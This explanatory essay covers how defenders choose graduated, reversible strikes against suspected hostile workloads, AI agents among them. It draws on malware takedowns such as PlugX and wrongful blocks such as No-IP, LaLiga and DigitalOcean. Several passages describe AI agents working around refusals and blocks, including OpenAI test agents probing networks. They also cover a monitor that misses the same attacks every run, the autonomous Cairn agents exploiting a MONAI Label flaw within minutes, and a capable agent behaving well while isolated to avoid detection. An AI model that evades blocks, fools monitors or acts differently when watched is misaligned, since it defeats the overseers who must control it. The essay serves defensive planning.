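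| Step | Cost to a benign tenant | Can the defender undo it? | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy logs and usage records | Some privacy | Yes, by deleting the copies | A record that an intruder can no longer erase |
| 2. Find a second source of a different kind | More privacy, if someone reads the tenant's requests | No, but it interrupts nothing | Support for the suspicion, or a reason to drop it |
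| 3. Ask the tenant, or the provider | Some staff time | No, and it warns a hostile operator | An explanation that the defender can check |
| 4. Limit outgoing traffic | Slow or failed uploads and backups | Yes, within minutes | Where the workload tries to send data, and what it tries next |
| 5. Pause it and take a snapshot | An interruption, and perhaps a failed calculation | Mostly | The contents of its memory |
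| 6. Isolate it | No service for the tenant's own customers | Mostly | What it does when the defender controls everything it can reach |
| 7. Stop it | Loss of service and of unsaved work | Partly | Whether the attack ends |
| 8. Delete it | Loss of its data | Only from a copy | Almost none |

The second source should have different weaknesses from the first, because repeating one test may add little. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran an AI monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight every time and missed 20 every time, and an eleventh run would probably have missed those 20 too. Records from another part of the system are more useful. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes how, in November 2025, Amazon's cloud business combined signals from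 several of its services to find criminals mining cryptocurrency with stolen access keys.

The defender should ask the tenant using contact details from before the trouble began, since anyone who stole the account may also be reading its email. An innocent tenant can often settle the matter quickly, for instance by naming the client who ordered a security test so that the defender can call them. Asking also alerts a hostile operator, so the defender should copy the records first and limit outgoing traffic while waiting for the answer.

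Limiting traffic can prevent a lot of harm relative to the disruption it causes, because stolen data and attacks on other people both have to leave the machine. The workload's reaction can also help show whether it is hostile. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that an agent that broke into an Amazon decoy tried five ways to send out the fake data it had found, changing its approach after each failure.

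Unfortunately, benign agents do something similar. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, as saying that an agent refused without explanation looks for another way to the same goal. Amazon's agents behaved better when told why they had been refused. A defender could therefore give a reason with the block, and treat an agent that still looks for a way around it as more suspicious. Amazon recommends explaining refusals as a way to manage agents, though, not to detect hostile ones.

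To pause a virtual machine, the hypervisor stops giving it processor time and saves its memory and disk as a snapshot. The memory may contain the agent's instructions and the keys it has been using, which disappear if the machine is switched off. A resumed machine continues where it stopped, but its connections may have timed out, and a calculation spread over many machines can fail when one of them stops responding. Graphics processors are harder to pause because ordinary snapshots leave out their memory. The snapshot also contains everything the tenant was working on, such as patient records, so the provider needs rules about who may open it.

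After pausing a machine, the provider can resume it in isolation, on a closed network, to watch what its programs try to reach and send them harmless replies. A capable agent may notice the odd replies and behave well until the test ends, so good behaviour during isolation is weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

Deletion is rarely urgent on a provider's own servers. Once a workload has stopped and nobody outside can restart it, erasing the disk adds little safety and makes a mistake harder to correct. Deletion is more useful on a hijacked machine in a home or office, where the malware will otherwise restart when the owner turns the machine on.

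### How much time a defender has

These steps take time, and a campaign that Amazon disclosed on 20 November 2026 shows how little time there may be. The attackers used Cairn, an open-source framework that lets AI agents search for a path from a starting point to a goal. Moses reports that the operator, whom Amazon links to China, gave the agents a simple goal, "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) adds that the operator supplied a list of addresses belonging to universities in East Asia outside mainland China, and that the campaign began on 8 September.

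The agents got in through MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images. It had a flaw, apparently unknown to anyone else, that let users write files to parts of the server that should have been off limits. The agents went from mapping the program's interface to writing files in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they planted a file that Python loads whenever it starts, then asked MONAI Label to begin a training job. The job started Python, which loaded the file and gave the agents full control of the server.

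A half-hour investigation that began with the agents' first request would have finished about 19 minutes too late to stop them writing files. Elastic, which sells security software, reports that its staff used to spend 30 minutes investigating an alert and that an automated system now does it in under three. The system uses fixed database queries to close the obvious false alarms, and its own AI agents examine the rest before an analyst opens the case.

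The 11 minutes were also the fastest part of a slow campaign. At one university, the agents attacked a database server for about 16 hours, and all 148 series of operations failed. At another, they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, which also failed, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026). That is more than one guess a second, which is easy to notice. A defender at either university could have spent an hour checking and still had time to act. But if the MONAI Label server belonged to a third university, its staff had no earlier attack to warn them.

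Other Cairn users worked at a similar pace. Help Net Security reports that the security company NorForge traced more than 1,100 attack projects to one group. About one task in ten reached its goal, and successful tasks took just under 23 hours on average. Defenders therefore need some measures that take effect within minutes, but they will often have hours to decide on the more harmful measures.

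### Automatic action and its limits

Amazon advises defenders to automate responses to high-confidence detections and have people oversee the outcomes instead of reviewing every action, because agents can act faster than many security teams can sort their alerts. Brandwine adds that people are a poor safeguard when they have to approve many actions, because they check carefully at first, then adequately, then badly.

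The phrase "high-confidence" is the weak point of this advice, because a detector's score can be far too high when hostile workloads are rare, and automation multiplies any mistake. Brandwine's complaint about human reviewers is fair, but when tired reviewers approve everything, it is better to show them fewer and more important decisions than to let software delete a customer's data.

A reasonable compromise is to automate only actions the defender can undo. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends something similar, containing some behaviour immediately and leaving the rest to human judgment. The decision to automate can also depend on how much an action would stop. Axios describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. Halting one request automatically seems acceptable, but a person should approve closing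 the account.

A reversible action can still do a lot of harm if nobody reverses it soon. In the previous section's example, two independent tests flagged about 45 hostile workloads and 100 benign ones. Suppose the provider automatically pauses all 145 and has ten investigators, who each need 30 minutes per case. The last tenants would wait seven and a half hours. If each case took three minutes, they would wait 45 minutes. The provider could lift every pause after ten minutes, but that would also release hostile workloads that nobody had examined. It might do better to replace the pause with a limit on outgoing traffic until an investigator is free.

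After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began using an AI monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. According to Axios, staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before this change, in June 2026, OpenAI's responders had let the agents' network probing continue because it came from an official test. The company says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

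This rule suits OpenAI because it would lose only some test results from a mistaken pause. A cloud provider that paused a customer's business whenever its staff were too busy to answer an alarm would soon lose customers. Half an hour is also nearly three times as long as the Cairn agents took to start writing files, which may be one reason OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

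### Scales for larger emergencies

Published plans for AI emergencies also arrange their measures in steps, but on a much larger scale. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers catastrophes in which people can regain control of an AI only at extreme cost. He distinguishes an AI that deliberately resists control from systems that get out of control by accident, for instance because many agents interact too fast for people to supervise.

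| Class | AI that resists control | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points at which a person must approve |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on computing |
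| 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

All eight steps in the earlier table belong to Class 0. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls. Against an AI that resists, he wants people to authorise each stage and to keep the measures in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

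The choice between the two columns depends on intent, which may be unclear during an attack. OpenAI's agents worked around blocks as an adversary would, yet most were apparently still trying to pass a test. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify an emergency, and he argues that the response should work even if detection and verification go poorly. His argument is plausible for a circuit breaker that resets within minutes, but a government that cut off a region's electricity on a false alarm could kill people who depend on medical equipment at home.

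### Removing PlugX

A few strikes affect only their intended target, so the defender doesn't need to be sure of each machine beforehand. In a well-documented example, the US Justice Department announced in January 2025 that it had removed the PlugX malware from American computers. PlugX let hackers run commands and steal files on Windows computers, and this version spread through USB drives. The FBI attributed it to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that it says the Chinese government pays.

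The malware contained the address of one command-and-control server. By September 2023 its operators no longer held that address, and two researchers at the French security company Sekoia took it over for seven dollars. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, report that infected computers were soon contacting them about a thousand times a second. French police later took control of the server and worked with the FBI. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* describes the removal, which went as follows:

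1. An infected computer contacted the server and asked for commands, as the malware's makers had designed it to do.
2. The server used one of the malware's own commands to ask for the computer's IP address.
3. If the address was in the United States, the server sent another built-in command, which told PlugX to delete itself.
4. PlugX deleted its files and the settings that started it with the computer, then stopped and removed the program itself.

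The FBI told the court that only PlugX on American computers would receive the deletion command. A healthy computer that contacted the server by chance would have had no PlugX to carry out the command. The harm of hitting an innocent machine was therefore close to zero, so even weak evidence that a particular machine was infected met the threshold for acting. The FBI still had to show that the command did not harm infected machines. Its tests confirmed that the command left their legitimate files and functions alone and sent back none of their content.

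Sekoia had developed a second method, which sent the infected computer a new program to run. The program could also clean an infected USB drive if it was plugged in at the time, but had to move and delete files on it to do so. Aimé and Meslay call this method "very intrusive". The international operation mostly used the self-delete command, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The operation sent 59,475 payloads to 5,539 addresses in ten countries, nearly 11 per address. Several computers may have shared an address, and some were probably reinfected by USB drives that the command had not cleaned.

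The American part of the operation ran under nine successive warrants from August 2024 to 3 January 2025. By the Justice Department's count, it removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. Home IP addresses change, which probably explains part of the gap.

Most owners didn't know that their computers were infected, or that the FBI was about to send those computers a command. The court let the FBI delay telling them until 11 January 2025, because publicity might have prompted the hackers to alter the malware on machines that still had it. The FBI then sent notices and a copy of the warrant to the owners' internet providers, and asked the providers to pass them on. It also planned to publish a notice on its website for owners the providers didn't reach.

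### An earlier removal

In April 2021, the FBI had to find infected Microsoft Exchange email servers itself. Hackers had broken into tens of thousands of them and left web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server through a web address. The Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents and [Proposed] Order* (2021) lists the web shells and the exact location of each. FBI staff were to connect to each one, enter its password, copy it as evidence and then tell the server to delete that one file.

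This method also partly confirmed the target, because a server without the web shell would have had nothing at that location to accept the password. The FBI tested the deletion command on its own server and briefed an outside expert on the code. It planned to email owners whose contact details appeared in public records of website names, and obtained permission to wait up to 30 days before doing so.

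Unlike the PlugX operation, the 2021 one kept a copy of what it removed. It also left more for owners to do. The Justice Department warned that they might still have to fix the flaw in Exchange and remove hackers who had moved elsewhere in their networks. Deleting an intruder's tool is a limited strike, which made it safe enough to use on strangers' servers.

When the FBI removed hijacked routers from the KV Botnet, another network of infected devices, it also made changes to prevent reinfection. The Justice Department said owners could reverse these changes by restarting their routers. A defender who has to alter somebody else's machine could make the changes just as easy to reverse, so the owner can undo a mistake without first finding out who made it.

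### Why an adaptive AI is harder to remove

PlugX was an unusually easy target. Its copies behaved alike, so a command that worked on a few test machines would work on thousands. Aimé and Meslay note that its encryption was too weak to authenticate the sender of a command, so anyone who held the server's address could control it. OpenAI's agents had a similar weakness until some of them began to sign their messages.

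An agent can also respond to the removal itself. The Next Web describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Google's Gemini model to navigate the phone and block its own uninstallation. In 2024, the hackers behind a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices also tried to stop the FBI from disrupting it, but failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. Unlike a few human operators, who can attend to only a limited number of machines, an AI could respond differently on each one.

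Testing therefore gives less assurance. If an agent has rewritten its implants, a deletion command that was harmless in the laboratory may do nothing on some machines. An agent that expected the command could rig an implant to erase the owner's files when the command arrives. The defender should first try the command on a small random group of machines and check them before sending it to the rest. But the delay gives the agent a chance to notice, which is what the FBI feared from early publicity.

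Some self-confirming strikes should still work. If the owner of a stolen access key switches to a new one, the defender can cancel the old key, and only someone who shouldn't have had it will lose access. The same is true of shutting down accounts that the agents created for themselves. These strikes depend on how the agent got the key or account, so it can't escape them by changing its behaviour, though it may have other keys.

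### After the strike

For every strike, the defender should record the evidence, the estimated probability that the workload was hostile, the exact unit of action, and the person or program that made the decision. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether a mistake came from a bad test, a bad threshold or a mistyped account number.

If the target was benign, the provider can restore it from the snapshot. Restoring a hijacked machine takes more care, because the snapshot may contain the intruder's programs as well as the owner's. The provider or owner should first replace the stolen keys and fix the flaw that let the intruder in. For MONAI Label, no fix existed until 22 November, more than two months after the Cairn campaign began. Its developers advise anyone who exposed an older version to untrusted networks to check for suspicious file changes before restarting the service.

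Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) applies to hosting services, including cloud providers. If a provider suspends a customer's account or service because something the customer stored is illegal or breaks the provider's terms, it must send the customer a clear and specific statement of reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, its legal or contractual basis and the ways to challenge it, and must disclose any use of automated means. The Act exempts bulk commercial spam from this duty but not suspected hacking, although a detailed explanation may show a hostile operator how it was detected.

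The right to appeal is narrower than the right to reasons, because only online platforms, which spread their users' information to the public, must offer a free internal complaints system. Users must be able to complain for at least six months after each decision, and qualified staff must supervise the answers. The smallest companies are exempt. A firm that rents virtual machines privately may therefore have to rely on its contract or a court to get a decision reversed. It is still entitled to reasons, except possibly when the provider acted only on processor readings or traffic patterns, because Article 17 refers to information that the customer provided.

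A provider can offer more than the law requires. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal and have access to the snapshot. The tenant also needs a way to appeal without logging in, since the strike may have closed its only account.

The Act also requires all but the smallest hosting services to report every year on their moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools. A provider can't work out that rate from appeals alone, so it could have fresh reviewers examine a random sample of 300 strikes. If three were mistaken, the estimated error rate would be 1 per cent, and the true rate would probably lie between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent. The reviewers need the snapshots for this. If the provider has deleted the workloads without keeping copies, the reviewers can only reread the evidence it acted on.

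## Cases in which defenders hit the wrong party

Defenders hit the wrong party long before AI agents became a threat. The best-documented cases come from campaigns against malware, football piracy and cryptocurrency mining. In these cases, defenders struck domains, network addresses and accounts, the same targets they would strike to stop a hostile AI.

### Microsoft and No-IP

Home internet connections change their network address from time to time. No-IP, a service run by the Nevada company Vitalwerks, gives each customer a fixed hostname, such as example.no-ip.org, and keeps it pointed at the current address. People use it to reach a security camera or small server at home. In 2014, criminals also used it so that computers infected with two families of malware could always find the servers that controlled them.

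Microsoft's evidence was strong, though limited. One of its lawyers, Boscovich, wrote in *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption* (2014) that Microsoft had detected the two malware families more than 7.4 million times in a year. No-IP accounted for 93 per cent of the families' use of services of this type. On 19 June, without telling No-IP, Microsoft asked a federal court for control of 23 No-IP domains, and the judge agreed a week later. Microsoft was after 18,472 hostnames, according to CRN's *Timeline Of Events In Microsoft's Malware-Related Seizure of No-IP's Domains*.

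Microsoft meant its servers to answer every request for a name in the 23 domains, send requests for the listed hostnames to a dead end, and let the rest through. After the servers took over on 30 June, nearly 5 million hostnames stopped working and 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). No-IP blames badly configured servers that could not handle billions of requests a day, while Microsoft admitted only to a "technical error". EFF, an American digital rights group, calculated that the seizure was 99.6 per cent overbroad.

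The list of targets was also out of date. No-IP told Krebs on Security (2014) that only a little over 2,000 of the hostnames, about one in nine, were still active. It later said it had already banned many of the others.

CRN reports that apartment complexes lost the video feeds from their security cameras. In a press release two weeks later, No-IP (2014) described a man who could no longer check on his ageing father by camera, and a student whose newly published game got bad reviews because it did not work. Microsoft said it had restored all service by the morning of 1 July, but No-IP disputes this. Microsoft gave up 22 of the domains on 2 July and the last one on 3 July. Lemos's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (2014) reports that the last users came back online after nearly a week.

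So many customers complained that the mistake was obvious within hours. No-IP had learned of the case only that morning, when its chief executive received the court order at his home. In a settlement on 9 July, Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the criminals, and the two companies agreed to disable the malicious hostnames permanently.

No-IP says a phone call or an email would have achieved the same result. Boscovich had argued that the company did too little despite repeated public reports of abuse, but Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told Krebs that No-IP had always been responsive. Microsoft said it kept the case secret because the criminals would move elsewhere if warned. EFF replies that this justified keeping the case from the criminals but not from No-IP, which could have corrected Microsoft's understanding of No-IP's customers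 and warned Microsoft about the volume of traffic.

Kaspersky's *Gone fubar* reports that the seizure also disrupted at least a quarter of the advanced hacking groups the company was tracking. This benefit was unplanned, and it is a poor defence of the decision, since almost any strike on millions of people will hit some other criminals too.

Microsoft planned to act against individual hostnames, but it took control of whole domains, so every customer depended on Microsoft's filter working. If it had taken over one domain first, it would probably have discovered the shortage of capacity while the other 22 were still running normally.

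### Football piracy in Spain

On 18 December 2024, a Barcelona court allowed LaLiga, Spain's top football league, to have internet providers block network addresses that the league identifies as carrying unauthorized streams of its matches. Tech Times' *Spain's Parliament Votes to Rein In LaLiga's Mass IP Blockades* (2026) reports that LaLiga can update the list of addresses in real time without returning to a judge, and that people cut off by mistake have no procedure for seeking redress.

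The evidence that a pirate stream uses the address may well be correct, but thousands of unrelated websites may use it too because they rely on the same content delivery network.

OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measured the effect between January and June 2026. OONI is a non-profit that studies internet censorship with the help of volunteers who run its software. Its main method had three steps:

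1. Volunteers' devices in Spain tried to connect to various addresses, and a computer in Frankfurt tried the same ones.
2. OONI counted an address as blocked if more than 90 per cent of attempts from one Spanish network failed within an hour, while fewer than 1 per cent failed from Frankfurt.
3. It looked up the addresses of 9.2 million popular domains to find out which ones depended on a blocked address.

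The blocking affected about 554,500 domains, or 6 per cent, at least once. They included the sites of the Australian Senate, a court in Bergamo and Amnesty International in Ireland. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses disrupted more than 400,000 domains within a single hour.

The damage was concentrated in a few addresses. One address belonging to Squarespace, a website host, served 18,592 of the affected domains, whereas 4,286 Amazon addresses served 11,647, or fewer than three each on average. Digi, an internet provider, intercepted connections to 7,334 of the 7,441 affected addresses that OONI found, but those served only 10,759 domains in total. If OONI counted domains the same way for both groups, the other 107 addresses account for about 98 per cent of the affected domains.

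LaLiga could have spared nearly all the innocent sites by checking how many domains used an address before blocking it. This would also have left any pirate sites on those addresses online, but LaLiga could have asked the hosting company to remove them individually. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, complains that LaLiga prefers broad blocks to such limited requests.

OONI's total should be treated with some caution because it includes the pirate sites that LaLiga meant to block, and presumably many sites with hardly any Spanish visitors. OONI started its domain lookups on 4 May, so it had to match earlier blocks with later lookups. On the other hand, it could not detect blocks on addresses that its volunteers never tested. Teknófilo points out in *El Constitucional inadmite el recurso de RootedCON contra los bloqueos de IP* that Cloudflare, which has challenged the blocks in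 court, paid for part of the study.

Most providers lift the blocks soon after the match ends, so each one lasts a few hours, but the blocks return almost every weekend. A member of parliament told a committee about an app that a family used to locate a relative with dementia. The app stopped working because it shared a server with a blocked address.

Owners of blocked sites have declared losses of €1.83 million to an association of those affected, according to Que.es' *Tebas ha perdido, pero los bloqueos de LaLiga han costado* (2026). The association says it has verified more than €1.3 million of these losses. One owner, Álvaro Lozano, had planned to launch an event with an online form, but his potential customers saw a notice about football piracy instead. He says this made him look like a criminal.

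The €1.83 million should be compared with the piracy that the blocks prevent, rather than with the €600 million to €700 million that LaLiga estimates Spanish clubs lose to illegal broadcasts each year. NordVPN, whose service can be used to get around the blocks, argued in court that pirates' addresses often change within hours, so a list may be wrong by the time anyone applies it. Xataka's *LaLiga quería multar a las VPN que no bloquearan IPs* (2026) reports that on 19 May a court in Córdoba found a genuine technical dispute and refused to fine NordVPN for not blocking the listed addresses. The preliminary ruling left the main case open.

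Public criticism has not stopped the blocks. A parliamentary committee voted on 29 April 2026 to limit them, but the vote did not change the law. Camiña's *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (2026) reports that the blocks resumed with the new season.

On 27 November, the Constitutional Court declined to hear an appeal from RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association. Infobae's *El Tribunal Constitucional inadmite los recursos de amparo* (2026) attributes this to a lack of "special constitutional significance". The court also declined to hear Cloudflare's appeal, according to ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026). The court has not decided whether blocking a shared address is proportionate, so LaLiga can continue the blocking for now.

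### Piracy Shield in Italy

Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, uses a platform called Piracy Shield, which requires internet providers to block reported addresses and domains within 30 minutes. The blocks last almost indefinitely. AGCOM refused to publish the blocklist, but somebody had been posting a copy online since October 2024. In *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*, Prado and his colleagues confirmed that the copy was accurate by checking entries against the official tools for looking up one address at a time.

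In June 2025, the list contained 10,918 addresses. The researchers found that blocking them had made 6,712 domains completely unreachable as a side effect and partly affected another 402. They checked the domains one by one and confirmed that more than 500 were working websites unrelated to streaming. The typical site had been blocked for months. Many owners didn't know, and often found out only when users complained or emails from Italy failed to arrive.

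Long blocks also end up hitting the wrong party, because the next customer to rent a pirate's old IP address inherits the block. AGCOM's evidence may have been accurate when it acted but out of date three months later. About a quarter of the blocked addresses came from ranges that their holders lease out, which makes a change of customer more likely.

AGCOM seems to have reversed some blocks on shared hosting. Prado and his colleagues want it to put time limits on blocks, prefer blocking domains to blocking addresses, and publish each block immediately so that outsiders can spot mistakes. Spain's experience suggests that time limits alone would not be enough, because they help the next tenant of an address but not the sites that share it during a match.

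The researchers also found that nearly 77 per cent of the blocked addresses were in the European Union, where rights holders can pursue the pirates through the courts and the police. That would be slower than blocking but would not interrupt anyone else's website.

### DigitalOcean and Raisup

The cloud provider DigitalOcean made a different kind of mistake in 2019, when it locked out a small company called Raisup. It published an unusually frank account of what happened, *An Update on Last Week's Customer Shutdown Incident* (2019).

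On 29 May, Raisup started ten virtual machines in quick succession and ran their processors at almost full capacity. A program that looked for cryptocurrency mining detected this and checked the account's payment history. A good history would normally have protected Raisup, but Raisup was running on credit and had no payment history. The program switched off Raisup's machines and locked the account.

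Raisup replied to the automatic notice within 13 minutes and waited 12 hours for an employee to unlock the account. The employee forgot to mark the account as approved for heavy processor use, so about three hours later the same program locked it again for the same reason. Raisup replied within 20 minutes and waited 29 hours before another employee permanently rejected its appeal.

That employee also cited a login key that Raisup shared with an older account. A shared key is decent evidence that two accounts have the same owner, but weak evidence that either is mining cryptocurrency. The employee was supposed to check the program's work but instead added weak evidence for the same suspicion.

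DigitalOcean reversed the decision less than four hours later, after Raisup's owner complained on Twitter. By the company's timeline, the two lock-outs totaled about 46 hours. After restoring access, the company said in a tweet quoted by The Register (2019) that it had not destroyed any of the customer's resources. It could correct the mistake because it had switched the machines off and kept the data.

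Locking the whole account was also more than necessary. One purpose of the program was to protect other customers from heavy processor use, and slowing down the ten new machines would have done that.

DigitalOcean says that most appeals come from real abusers. That may be true, but believing it can make reviewers careless. If nine in ten appeals were dishonest, an employee who rejected them all unread would be right 90 per cent of the time but would wrongly reject every innocent customer who appealed.

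The company said it was considering several changes. Two employees would have to review an appeal before a final rejection and give their reasons. The program would need a person's approval to switch off accounts more than 90 days old. After an employee unlocked an account, automated systems would not act against it for a while.

These changes would have helped Raisup, but a hostile operator could exploit the last one by persuading an employee to unlock an account and then attacking during the quiet period. The 90-day rule would also slow the response to stolen accounts, which are often old.

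### Why reversals understate the error rate

If Raisup's owner had given up after the rejection, DigitalOcean's records would have shown a correct strike and an unsuccessful appeal. Anthropic's figures have the same weakness. The 42,000 bans it reversed in the first half of 2026 were 0.4 per cent of the 11.4 million it imposed, but that would be the error rate only if everyone banned by mistake had appealed and won. A better estimate is:

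mistaken bans = reversals ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

If a third of wrongly banned users appeal and four in five of them succeed, Anthropic would have made about 157,500 mistakes, or 1.4 per cent of its bans. If only a tenth appeal, the figure rises to 525,000, or 4.6 per cent. These rates are guesses, and some reversals may have been lenient decisions for users who had broken the rules, which would lower the estimate.

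The share of wrongly hit parties who appeal depends heavily on the type of strike. Someone who cannot log in knows at once that something is wrong, but the Italian site owners often did not know they had been blocked, and the Spanish ones had no procedure for appealing. A defender who blocks addresses therefore learns very little about its error rate from a lack of complaints.

### The November 2026 outages

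An alarming event can lead a defender to target the wrong party even when there is no attacker. In November 2026, three large American organisations suffered failures within five days.

| Organisation | What failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and other services, for almost 24 hours from 12 November | A software bug dating from July, rerouted traffic and a temporary loss of server capacity |
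| Federal Aviation Administration | Communications between air traffic control centres, which stopped departures nationwide for several hours on 13 November | A router replacement |
| JPMorgan Chase | Some banking transactions, on 16 November | A software bug |

UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) adds that more than 80 per cent of the servers in the affected part of Microsoft's network were unavailable at one point. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights on 13 November, though the order to stop departures did not cause all of the cancellations. STL.News' *Three Major Outages* (2026) gives the times of Microsoft's outage, and PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* gives the causes of the disruptions at the aviation agency and the bank.

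People had already been spreading rumours of a worldwide cyberattack planned for 17 November, and Apple and the National Security Agency also had outages that day. IBTimes UK reports that even Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary who had passed on a contact's suspicion of a superintelligence, described the failures as unrelated.

The case for a hostile AI rested almost entirely on timing. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times for *'It's not fine'* (2026) that so many failures were unlikely to be coincidence and pointed to a shared cause. He may be right, but his examples were a common supplier, update or dependency, such as AI, and none of these need be hostile. After the first failures, journalists and the public were looking for more, so they saw outages that would normally have attracted little notice as part of a pattern.

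AI may still have played an indirect part. Senator Mark Warner thinks AI now finds security flaws so quickly that organisations are installing too many fixes at once. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, suspects this caused the National Security Agency's outage, according to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. The theory is plausible, but Microsoft's account of a bug dating from July and a shortage of capacity gives it little direct support. Even if Warner is right, there was no hostile workload to strike.

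Nobody struck, so the outages were at most a near miss, but they show how late the evidence can arrive. Microsoft published its detailed explanation on 16 November, three days after its services recovered. If officials had disconnected its servers on the 13th to contain an AI that did not exist, they would have prolonged an outage that affected governments and businesses around the world.

### Two kinds of failure

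Better evidence would have kept DigitalOcean from identifying the wrong party, but it would not have helped most of the people LaLiga cut off. Blocking the Squarespace address would disrupt thousands of other sites even if LaLiga were certain that a pirate was using it. LaLiga needed a way to block less than the whole address. In some cases, defenders both identified the wrong party and acted too broadly.

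| Case | Was the wrong party identified? | Was the unit of action too large for the right target? | What could have reduced the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-IP, 2014 | Partly. Microsoft accused No-IP's owner along with the criminals, and most of the listed hostnames were inactive | Yes. Microsoft took over 23 domains to reach 18,472 hostnames | Asking No-IP to remove the hostnames |
| Spain, 2025–26 | Sometimes, if a pirate had already moved to another address | Yes. Each block hit every site at the address | Checking how many sites shared an address, and asking the host to remove the pirate |
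| Italy, as measured in June 2025 | Yes, once a new customer had received the address | Yes, while pirates and other customers shared it | Expiry dates, a public list and blocking by domain |
| DigitalOcean, 2019 | Yes. Raisup was not mining cryptocurrency | There was no right target, but locking the whole account made the mistake worse | Asking what the machines were doing, and slowing them down meanwhile |
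| Outages, November 2026 | Only in speculation about AI | No strike took place | Waiting for the technical explanations |
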